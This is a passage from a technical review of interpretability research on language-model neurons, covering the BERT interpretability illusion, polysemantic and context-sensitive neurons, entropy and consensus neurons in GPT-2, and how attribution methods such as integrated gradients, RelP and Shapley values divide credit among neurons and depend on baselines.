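Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 for German at some point in training, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on predictions in German or English. Some of the 229 may not have been specific to German. The test compared German only with English, so a neuron that fired on all non-English text would have passed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many such neurons in another family of models.

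### The BERT illusion

The best-known warning about labels that fail in wider text is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which predates these Pythia studies. Its "neurons" are a different kind of unit from those in the Pythia studies. Each is a hidden-state coordinate, one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer at the marker that BERT places at the start of its input. Researchers often use this vector as a summary of the whole sentence.

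They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, from four collections:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 passages from a question-answering data set drawn from Wikipedia
- 203,736 passages from Wikipedia more generally
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

For each coordinate, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest activations in a given collection. On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering data, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, characters took out an object, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. Each collection alone would have suggested a clear but different meaning for neuron 221.

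To measure how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they shared a pattern. The sets came from 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions, and 29 random draws of sentences. A random direction is a mixture of all 768 coordinates in random proportions. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the researchers had selected them.

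| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences that fit a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations of a neuron | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Furthest along a random direction | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random draw | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns were much more common than expected by chance, but they changed from one collection to another. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. The random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons.

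Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each collection covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of BERT's hidden-state space. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The Quora questions furthest along a given direction may therefore be far from the sentences in the novels that are furthest along it. When the researchers compared pairs of collections, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other, so some of the patterns came from activations that were not especially high compared with those in the wider text.

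The way BERT arranges sentences may explain why patterns appear at all. It places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to include neighbours that share a topic. To test this explanation, the researchers compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without one (0.026 against 0.010, where 1 would be complete overlap), and the difference was statistically clear. But both overlaps are small, so the test gives only limited support to the researchers' conclusion that the patterns come mainly from local neighbourhoods.

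The third cause is that annotators, like people in general, tend to see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions.

Some directions in BERT have a more stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more common along a direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only in the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own. To look for the first two, they sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four for only 1.9% of pairs, most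 often for common words such as "can" and "is". That is still far more than chance would produce in four datasets at once, but most of the associations were specific to particular datasets.

The changing patterns in neuron 221 don't show that this coordinate has any meaning of its own. It appears to have several unrelated meanings, like the compound-word neurons, but so do random directions. The result is unsurprising for a hidden-state coordinate, because nothing in the architecture makes individual coordinates special.

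In the compound-word experiments of 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found that the best individual MLP neurons in Pythia 1B identified the phrases more accurately than the best random mixtures of neurons. The BERT study therefore doesn't establish that MLP neurons are no more meaningful than random directions. But an explanation can still seem right if researchers check it only on the kind of data that produced it. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models develop during training, repeats this lesson from the BERT study as a current warning.

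Using varied text removes part of the problem. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied MLP neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights strongly favour one token. They argue that the illusion may not affect such neurons, because a neuron that promotes "only" or "number" is likely to do so in any context. Their prompts also came from the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other sources, and each of the 50 sets of top prompts they checked drew on at least two of these sources. But they looked only at the 20 prompts with the strongest activations, and they acknowledge that the illusion could return if those came from one kind of text. This happened even with varied text for the neuron that responds to "prime factors", where the German fragment took most of the top places.

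### How common are mixed neurons?

Later surveys of whole models suggest that only a minority of neurons have a simple description. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 project by Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to write a short description of each neuron in a GPT-2 model. For just over 1,000 neurons, activations predicted from the description correlated with the real ones at 0.8 or higher. The descriptions failed to capture what the vast majority of neurons did.

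A neuron that seems to have one meaning can turn out to have several. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) re-examined a neuron that OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic" in 2023 and found that it responds to a highly varied set of concepts. In Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, *DUNE* (2026) describes one neuron that responds to web styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The second neuron's description scored 0.93 in an automated test, so a high score did not mean that the neuron responded to only one kind of text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that describe a neuron in a single pass tend to miss its multiple meanings.

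Methods that give one neuron several descriptions can also overstate how many meanings it has. PRISM defines a concept as a cluster of inputs that produce similar activations, but a neuron with several clusters may still have one meaning. Gurnee and colleagues call such neurons faceted. Their example fires on knives, forks and spoons, which would form three clusters but share the meaning "cutlery". A neuron that fires on dice and poetry would be polysemantic, though nobody has formally defined shared meaning.

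Some neurons keep their grammatical role in running text. Gurnee and colleagues' 2024 study of GPT-2 compared five copies of the model, each trained from different random starting values, to find neurons that fired on the same inputs in every copy over 100 million tokens. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed the threshold, compared with 4.2% in the small model. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, and many responded selectively to plurals, negation or particular verb forms. The researchers checked the labels by measuring how much of the variation in a neuron's activation they explained across all tokens. This is a harder test than using a balanced set, because any other input the neuron responds to lowers the label's score.

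Many of these neurons had near-duplicates that responded to the same feature, but few had nearly identical weights. The duplicates may share one common feature while each also responds to its own rarer ones. Or they may all compute the same feature with different errors, so that combining them gives the model a more reliable signal. The study could not determine which explanation is right. If the first is right, even a neuron whose label fits well across 100 million tokens may have other meanings too rare to affect the measurements much.

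## How can a narrow detector play a broader role in context?

A grammatical label can fit a neuron on a test set but fail in ordinary text for at least four reasons. Unrelated features may overlap in the neuron's input, or the model may group words differently than a grammarian would. Attention can bring in information about the surrounding text, so the same word activates the neuron in one document but not in another. Even when the activation is the same, its effect on the prediction depends on what the rest of the model has computed. All four can be true of one neuron, but detecting them takes different experiments.

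### Overlapping features

A neuron's input weights reduce the whole hidden state to a single number, $w \cdot h$. Suppose the hidden state is a sum of feature directions $d_f$, each multiplied by the strength $x_f$ of that feature in the current text. Then

$$w \cdot h = \sum_f x_f\,(w \cdot d_f)$$

Every feature whose direction overlaps with $w$ contributes to the neuron's activation, which depends only on the total of these contributions. Neuron A, the invented neuron that responds to plural nouns and closing brackets, could have an overlap of 1 with the plural-noun direction and 0.7 with the bracket direction.

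In a model that uses superposition, small overlaps are unavoidable, but the neuron's bias can cancel them. If four features are present and each overlaps by 0.1, they add 0.4 to the neuron's input, and a bias of −0.5 keeps it inactive. The bias also cuts the response to a plural noun from 1 to 0.5. Doubling both the weights and the bias restores that response to 1, and the four overlaps together still leave the neuron's input below zero once the bias is added.

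Large input weights combined with large negative biases are therefore a sign of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the two for every neuron in the Pythia models they studied and found that this combination was strongest in the early layers. They infer that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. This evidence is indirect and can't identify which features share a particular neuron. Identifying them requires ablating the neuron on each kind of input, as with neuron A.

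### Categories that cut across grammar

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so the model benefits from grouping words that affect what follows in similar ways, whether or not linguists group them. The neuron that fires on passive verbs and on the "by" next to them is probably an example. Evidence that would support this explanation is that ablating the neuron has similar effects where its firing is expected and where it is unexpected, and that the two kinds of firing share a property.

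The output weights can help to identify the property. Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons that always fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence, and calculated how much each neuron directly raises or lowers every token's logit. The neurons raised the logits of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lowercase ones, as the label "end of sentence" would suggest. But the lowercase tokens whose logits rose most included "amazon" and "wordpress", so the neurons probably also help to complete web addresses, which contain full stops.

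The same calculation shows that these neurons promote words that often open a sentence, rather than capitalised tokens in general. Among capitalised tokens, "Finally" and "However" rose the most, while proper nouns and the symbols for chemical elements were among those that fell the most.

A model's categories may also change with its size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have a single neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting online. A probe for "all capitals" would then find a good match in the small model and only partial matches in the larger one, even though the larger model makes finer distinctions.

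### The same word in different texts

Attention adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state before an MLP layer receives it, so a neuron in that layer can respond to a word and its surroundings together. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B that fires on the keyword "return" only in code written in Go, although many other programming languages use the same keyword.

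The natural test is to keep the word fixed and change the text around it. If the neuron's activation changes, the context must be responsible. A word like "the" suits this test better than a word like "bank", whose sense could also change with the context.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found neurons of this kind in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. The usual approach is to record activations on a large collection of text. Gibson instead worked mostly from the model's weights, plus a single "calibration text":

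1. Split attention into position and content. A transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. In the first layer, the weight that a head gives to token $i$ is approximately

$$\frac{p_i\,c_i}{\sum_j p_j\,c_j}$$

where $p_i$ depends on the token's position and $c_i$ on which token it is.

2. Fix the denominator. The sum in the denominator depends on every token in the text, so no single token makes a fixed contribution. But six of the heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. For these heads the denominator is an average over many tokens, and it varies fairly little between ordinary texts. Gibson measured it on the calibration text and treated it as a constant.

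3. Calculate what each word contributes. With the denominators fixed, the combined effect of the six heads on neuron $n$'s input is approximately $\sum_i p_i\,C_n(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. The number $C_n(x)$ is what an occurrence of token $x$ adds to the neuron's input, before the weighting for position. It can be calculated for the entire vocabulary, including words that never appear in the calibration text.

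4. Select the sensitive neurons. Gibson set the current token to "the", placed it halfway through the longest text the model can process, and kept neurons whose 20th-largest contribution, ignoring sign, was above a threshold.

This procedure found hundreds of neurons. For neuron 704, the largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "favour", "Labour", "BBC" and "£", and the largest negative ones from tokens such as "color", "GOP" and "gotten". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It had not activated on the calibration text, so inspecting its activations there would have revealed nothing.

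A part-of-speech test would give "the" the same label in a London newspaper and a Texan one, but neuron 704 gets a positive push in the London paper and a negative push in the Texan one. If all the test sentences were British, a researcher might attribute the response to the word itself when it depends on the dialect.

Gibson compared the estimates with the actual contributions of the six heads on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the estimates typically left about 14% of the variance unexplained. They were less reliable for text with an unusual density of common function words. For example, the method systematically underestimated how strongly the Bible drives a neuron that responds to religious text.

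The evidence is good, but it covers only the first layer of one small model, with "the" as the current word. Models that encode position by rotating vectors, including Pythia, are much harder to decompose this way. Gibson also studied only what drives the neurons, so it remains open how much the model relies on neuron 704 when it chooses between "colour" and "color".

### A fixed output with a variable effect

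Suppose that on a certain token a neuron's fixed output vector adds exactly 1 to the margin of "are" over "is", meaning the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If these are the only two candidates and the margin is $m$, the probability of "are" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

After "The dogs", the rest of the model may already give "are" a margin of 4. The neuron raises the margin to 5 and the probability of "are" from 98.2% to 99.3%. After "The couple", which can take either verb, the margin might be −0.5 without the neuron. The neuron raises it to 0.5 and the probability from 38% to 62%.

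The neuron has the same effect on the logits after "The dogs" and after "The couple", multiplying the odds of "are" by about 2.7. But it changes which verb the model predicts only after "The couple", so an ablation study that counts changed predictions would miss its effect after "The dogs". A researcher can detect that effect by measuring the margin between the verbs' logits as well as the probability.

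The amount a neuron adds to the margin can also vary, because models normalise the hidden state before they calculate the logits. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the hidden state's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. A neuron that adds 2 to the margin before the division adds 1 after it if the standard deviation is 2, but 0.5 if larger vectors from other components raise the standard deviation to 4.

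Some neurons work mainly by changing this divisor. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but hardly affect any token's logit directly. These neurons write almost entirely into a few directions that have almost no effect in the final conversion to logits. This makes the hidden state larger, which increases the divisor and shrinks everything else. If this halves the two margins above, 4 becomes 2 and the probability of "are" falls from 98% to 88%, while −0.5 becomes −0.25 and the probability rises from 38% to 44%. Both predictions become less confident, but the more likely verb in each case stays the same.

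To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the ablation while holding the normalisation divisor at its original value. Freezing the divisor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect depends on normalisation in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

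Such a neuron can help or hurt the prediction, depending on whether the rest of the model is right. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model has correctly predicted the next token, but prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong.

A later experiment removed the normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant and fine-tuned the models to adapt. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of three entropy neurons raised the loss. In the version without LayerNorm, the same ablations had no effect. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons, but did not disable them.

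The divisor matters for other components too. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared the measured direct effects of attention heads with estimates that treat the divisor as fixed. The average error was about 49% of the average effect.

### The consensus neurons of GPT-2 Small

All of these explanations concern one neuron at a time. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, makes a further proposal: neurons with separate grammatical specialities can have a joint role, because the number of them that fire on a token indicates how the model handles it. The study covers the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons, and 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh calls seven of the neurons consensus neurons:

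| Neuron | Proposed speciality | Share of tokens it fires on | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Continuing a clause | 88.4% | "and", "but", "also" in mid-clause |
| 2361 | Elaborating a sentence | 84.1% | "that", "while", "neither" |
| 2460 | Embedding in prepositional phrases | 86.0% | "an", "into", "per" |
| 2928 | Sequence | 91.4% | ordinals, lists, parallel phrases |
| 1831 | Continuing a topic | 81.0% | phrases that stay on the topic |
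| 1245 | Roles of a verb's participants | 85.5% | "leadership", "one of the" |
| 2600 | Concrete reference | 79.2% | "$", dates, names |

These neurons are not detectors in the usual sense, because a neuron that fires on 86% of all tokens can't pick out prepositional phrases. The tokens on which it does not fire are more informative. The labels are also unstable. An earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), labelled neuron 2460 "content words", which is nearly the opposite of "into" and "per", and neuron 2 "general punctuation". That paper cautions that its labels come from inspecting the top tokens and have not been independently validated.

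The evidence for a joint role comes from counting how many of the seven fire on each token and then removing the output of the whole MLP layer. The middle column below, from *Darkness Visible*, gives the average amount that the MLP adds to the probability of the correct next token. The last column, from the earlier paper, gives the rise in perplexity when the MLP is removed. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.)

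| Consensus neurons firing | Probability added by the MLP (percentage points) | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +18.7 | 43.3% |
| 1 | +9.4 | 32.6% |
| 2 | +4.5 | 31.6% |
| 3 | +3.0 | 26.7% |
| 4 | +1.4 | 19.1% |
| 5 | −0.4 | 17.6% |
| 6 | −1.4 | 14.7% |
| 7 | −2.0 | 10.1% |

The rows don't cover exactly the same tokens in the two papers because the papers define firing differently. GPT-2's nonlinearity can give slightly negative values, and *Darkness Visible* counts a neuron as firing if its activation is above 0.1 or below -0.1. The earlier paper counts only activations above 0.1. None of the seven neurons fires on 206 of 204,800 tokens (0.1%) under the *Darkness Visible* rule, compared with 2.3% under the earlier paper's rule.

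In both columns, the MLP matters less when more of the seven fire. Balogh goes further and concludes that the MLP is counterproductive when five or more fire, but that conclusion depends on the measure. Suppose the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.01 with the MLP, and 0.90 and 0.001 without it. Removing the MLP raises the average probability but worsens perplexity from about 11 to 33, because near-zero probabilities raise perplexity sharply. Perplexity is closer to what training optimises, and by that measure the MLP helps in every row. Even when all seven fire, the MLP moves more correct tokens into first place (7,674) than out of it (3,530).

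The pattern comes from training, since an untrained copy of GPT-2 Small doesn't show it. But part of it follows from how Balogh chose the neurons. In the earlier paper, Balogh approximated the layer with a linear function and looked for neurons whose firing rates differed most between tokens where the approximation worked well and tokens where it failed. The seven chosen neurons fire on 75% to 99% of the first group and 16% to 26% of the second, so a count based on them was likely to predict how much the MLP contributes. Only 10 of 1,000 random sets of neurons with broadly similar firing rates showed a larger difference in the size of the MLP's output. This rules out firing rates as the explanation, but Balogh did not select the random sets for the same link to nonlinearity.

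The count may still track a real feature of the context. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), also by Balogh, trained a classifier to determine when a linear approximation could replace an MLP in GPT-2. A version given only the contextual part of the MLP's input did almost as well as one given the full input, and the current token's identity added essentially nothing.

The causal evidence is weaker. Removing the whole MLP shows that the layer matters more on some tokens than on others, but not that the seven neurons are the reason. The more targeted tests were on other neurons. Neuron 2123 tends to fire when the seven don't, and zeroing it changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Zeroing it along with 19 others that are active on the same tokens raised perplexity by 2.1%. Neither paper reports ablating the seven as a group.

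One result fits the idea that a group's effect depends on context. Zeroing five of those 20 neurons, including 2123, raised perplexity by 2.4% on tokens where few consensus neurons fired and lowered it by 0.4% where many did. Averaged over all tokens, perplexity rose by only 0.2%, and that figure alone would have made the five look unimportant.

The architecture also limits what the seven consensus neurons could do together. Neurons in one MLP layer all receive the same input, and none receives another's activation, so the seven can't switch the rest of their layer on or off. Because this is the last layer, no later MLP or attention head receives their output. They can influence the prediction only through the vectors they add and the effect of those vectors on the final normalisation. Balogh accepts part of this, describing the scheme as a way to read the layer's behaviour and comparing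 neuron 2123 to a vote counter that doesn't affect the election.

Four of the 20 neurons (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. Balogh describes 584 and 2378 as suppressing wrong candidates, but Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons have little direct effect on particular tokens and mostly lower the model's overall confidence. The descriptions probably differ because Balogh examined which neurons fire together and what they fire on, while Stolfo and colleagues traced how the neurons' output reaches the prediction.

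Whether larger models contain a similar group is unknown. Balogh looked in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large and did not find the clear pattern, but the detailed comparison used neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 2123 in another, so a fair test would require searching for each model's own consensus neurons.

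## How is a prediction credited to a neuron that carries several meanings?

Researchers usually trace a prediction by giving each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron contributed to it. Even a fully accurate score may not show what the neuron was responding to.

An invented neuron makes this easy to see. In the text "The guests, the cook and the waiters", the next word might be "are". On "waiters", the neuron receives one signal for a plural noun and another for being in a list. Its activation is

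$$a = \max(0,\; 2.0\,P + 1.5\,L - 0.5)$$

where $P$ is 1 on a plural noun and 0 elsewhere, and $L$ is 1 in a list and 0 elsewhere. Here both are 1, so the activation is 3.0. Each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit of "are", and we can assume that the neuron has no other effect. It therefore contributes 1.2 to the logit. How much of that is due to the plural?

### Three ways to compute a score

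The most direct way to measure a neuron's effect on a prediction is ablation, also called activation patching, but it takes a separate run for every neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with between about 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons each, so patching a model's neurons one by one would take hundreds of thousands of runs for a single text.

A shortcut is to calculate only the neuron's direct contribution to the logit, as we did to get 1.2, and leave out any effect it has through later layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this direct logit attribution.

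Gradients include those indirect effects. Let $m$ be the quantity to explain, such as the logit of "are" or its margin over "is". The gradient $\partial m/\partial a_i$ is the rate at which $m$ changes as neuron $i$'s activation changes, and one backward pass through the model gives it for every neuron. The simplest score is activation times gradient:

$$s_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

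This score estimates how much $m$ would fall if the activation were set to zero, assuming a constant slope, but the slope often changes. Suppose later layers turn an activation $x$ into $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The result rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an activation of 2 the slope is zero, so the score is zero, even though setting the activation to zero would lower the result by 1.

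Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. Instead of using the slope at one point, the method averages it along a straight path from a baseline value $a_i'$ to the actual activation:

$$s_i = (a_i - a_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{a_i' + \alpha(a_i - a_i')} d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of zero, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. Niu, Liu and colleagues used this formula with a zero baseline to locate neurons for grammatical number in BERT (*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, 2024).

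If only one neuron moves along the path, the integral equals the patching effect exactly, but scoring every neuron this way would again require separate runs for each. To score many neurons in the same few passes, researchers have to move them together, and the method then divides the joint change among them. They also have to choose what to move. Arora and colleagues explain that the original method was designed for a network's inputs, and that several incompatible versions for internal neurons have followed. Some move the neurons' activations, while others move the input text's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens), which changes the activations as a result.

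RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the structure of the gradient score but change how the gradient is calculated:

$$s_i = (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial a_i}$$

After the model processes the text as usual, the backward pass treats some numbers from that run as constants: the divisors used in normalisation, the weights that attention gave to earlier tokens, and the factor by which each neuron's nonlinearity scaled its input. For example, SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama models, multiplies an input of 2 by 0.88 to give about 1.76. The ordinary slope at that point is 1.09, because the factor rises with the input. Multiplying this slope by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the actual output. With the factor frozen, the slope is 0.88, and multiplying it by the input gives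 the actual output.

Gated neurons need another adjustment because they multiply two terms that both depend on the input. If the input is 3 and the neuron multiplies it by itself, the output is 9, but the slope is 6, and multiplying the slope by the input gives 18, twice the output. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. Arora and colleagues show that with this "half rule", the scores in a Llama-style model keep the same total from layer to layer, a property called completeness.

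### How accurate are the scores?

RelP can approximate activation patching much more closely than ordinary gradients do. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to complete a phrase such as "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. However, the test scored whole layer outputs, not individual neurons.

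RelP also misses some effects because of what it freezes. It holds the normalisation divisor constant, so it should give very little credit to entropy neurons, which work mainly through that divisor. It also doesn't fix the flat example. At an activation of 2, the later nonlinearity outputs zero, so its frozen factor and the score are both zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more general objection to layer-wise relevance propagation, the older method from which RelP takes its rules. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and the method may then assign their inputs different scores. This is a serious problem for explaining which inputs mattered, but less so for studying internal neurons, where the researcher wants to know how the network carries out the computation. Even then, part of the score comes from the propagation rules.

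For ordinary gradients, most of the error comes from the layers after the neuron. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of changing an activation by $\delta$ as a series. For a single neuron it begins

$$\Delta m = m'(a)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,m''(a)\,\delta^2 + \dots$$

The gradient score keeps only the first term. The second depends on $m''(a)$, the rate at which the slope changes. The curvature of the neuron's own nonlinearity is a poor estimate of this. Across three model families, the network's actual curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Using the neuron's own curvature to correct the score produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

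Zhang and Wang propose comparing the sizes of the two terms. The gradient score is probably reliable if the second term is small relative to the first, but if they are about equal, even the score's sign may be wrong.

The choice of method strongly affects which neurons get credit. Li and Subramani compared a version of integrated gradients with RelP on six tasks and five models. For whole attention heads and MLP layers, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.36. They also built a neuron circuit for each task from the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. On average, only 16% of the neurons in either method's circuit were in both.

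### Dividing one number between two meanings

None of these problems affects the invented neuron. Its effect on the logit is linear, with a slope of 0.4 everywhere, so with a zero baseline all the methods give 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2, the same result as activation patching.

But the single score of 1.2 doesn't separate the contributions of the two features that activated the neuron. The formulas include the neuron's activation and its effect on later layers, but not what caused the activation. If an unrelated third feature had pushed the neuron to 3.0 on the same token, with the rest of the computation unchanged, the score would still be 1.2.

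We could try to divide the credit by removing one signal at a time. Without the plural signal, the activation is 1.0 and the contribution is 0.4, a drop of 0.8. Without the list signal, the activation is 1.5 and the contribution is 0.6, a drop of 0.6. The drops add up to 1.4, which is more than the neuron's total contribution of 1.2.

The excess comes from the −0.5 in the formula, a threshold the signals must exceed before the neuron fires. The threshold lowers the neuron's contribution to the logit by 0.2. When we remove one signal, the other still has to exceed the threshold, so the 0.2 isn't subtracted from either signal's measured effect. If we instead start with neither signal and add just one, the plural adds 0.6 and the list 0.4. The full 0.2 is now subtracted from each signal's effect, so the total is only 1.0.

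Economists have a standard way to share out a joint cost or benefit, the Shapley value. It considers every order in which the signals could arrive and averages what each one adds. The plural adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, which gives 0.7. The list adds 0.4 or 0.6, which gives 0.5. These do sum to 1.2. Integrated gradients can also divide the credit, by increasing both signals from 0 to 1 together. The neuron stays silent for the first seventh of the path, and the result is slightly different:

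| Rule | Plural | List | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each signal from the full text | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Add each signal on its own | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Integrated gradients over the two signals | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 |

The last two rows are nearly the same here, but they can differ greatly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because that input stays smaller along the whole path from zero. The Shapley value splits the credit equally. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

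The model never calculates these shares. Later layers receive one vector scaled by 3.0, not separate amounts for the plural and the list. The model does determine the neuron's contribution under each combination of signals: 0 with neither, 0.4 with the list alone, 0.6 with the plural alone and 1.2 with both. These four values show how the contribution would change if either signal or both were missing. Dividing the contribution into shares requires a rule from outside the model, so a claim that "58% of the effect was due to the plural" (0.7 out of 1.2) depends on that rule.

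Being in a list and being plural are related, since both suggest more than one thing, but the arithmetic would be the same for two unrelated features that share a neuron through superposition.

### The baseline changes the question

All the scores above used zero as the baseline. Other baselines give the same neuron different scores on the same token. Suppose its average activation in ordinary text is 0.5:

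| Baseline | Activation there | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.2 | The effect of the neuron's whole activation |
| Average over ordinary text | 0.5 | 1.0 | The effect of what is unusual here |
| "The guests, the cook and the waiter" | 1.0 | 0.8 | The effect of the change from singular to plural |
| "The waiters" | 1.5 | 0.6 | The effect of being in a list |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains the difference between the first two rows by splitting a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation. So a neuron that fires at nearly the same level on every token can have a large score with a zero baseline and a score near zero with an average one, and both scores can be correct.

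Zero is also ambiguous. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a baseline value stands for missing information but may also be a value that the network normally uses. Later layers would receive zero from the invented neuron on a singular noun outside a list. Setting its activation to zero on "waiters" therefore gives later layers a false signal that there is no plural and no list.

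Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage to the model's predictions. They tested this on attention heads and whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Small, using a name-completion task. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the average and 18% as much as a value from a randomly chosen input. None of the four replacements carries information about the current text, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing. By that reasoning, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the false signal.

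The last two rows of the table come closest to separating the neuron's meanings, because each comparison changes one signal and keeps the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend this kind of comparison for the same reason in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An activation in the middle of "The Colosseum is in" may carry the landmark's identity, the language of the text and the sentence's focus on a location. Replacing it with the activation from "The Louvre is in" tests the effect of the landmark's identity, while using the activation from an Italian version of the sentence tests the effect of the language.

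But a comparison only reveals what differs between the two texts. If a neuron responds to the list and both texts contain it, the neuron's activation will be the same in both and its score will be zero, however much the prediction depends on that neuron. Natural pairs can also be hard to find. Changing "waiters" to "waiter" is simple, but cutting the sentence down to "The waiters" removes other nouns along with the list and changes the word's position. For ordinary text with no obvious counterpart, Arora and colleagues used a zero baseline instead.

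The result also depends on the direction of the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose these are two plural neurons. If we put the singular text's value for one of them into the plural text, the other still produces the plural verb, so each neuron looks irrelevant when tested alone. If we put the plural text's value for either one into the singular text, that neuron alone restores the plural verb, so each looks fully responsible. When both neurons are necessary, the pattern reverses.

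### Looking at what drove the neuron

Choosing the right pair of texts requires guessing what the neuron might be responding to. Another option is to apply the same scoring methods to the neuron's activation to find what produced it.

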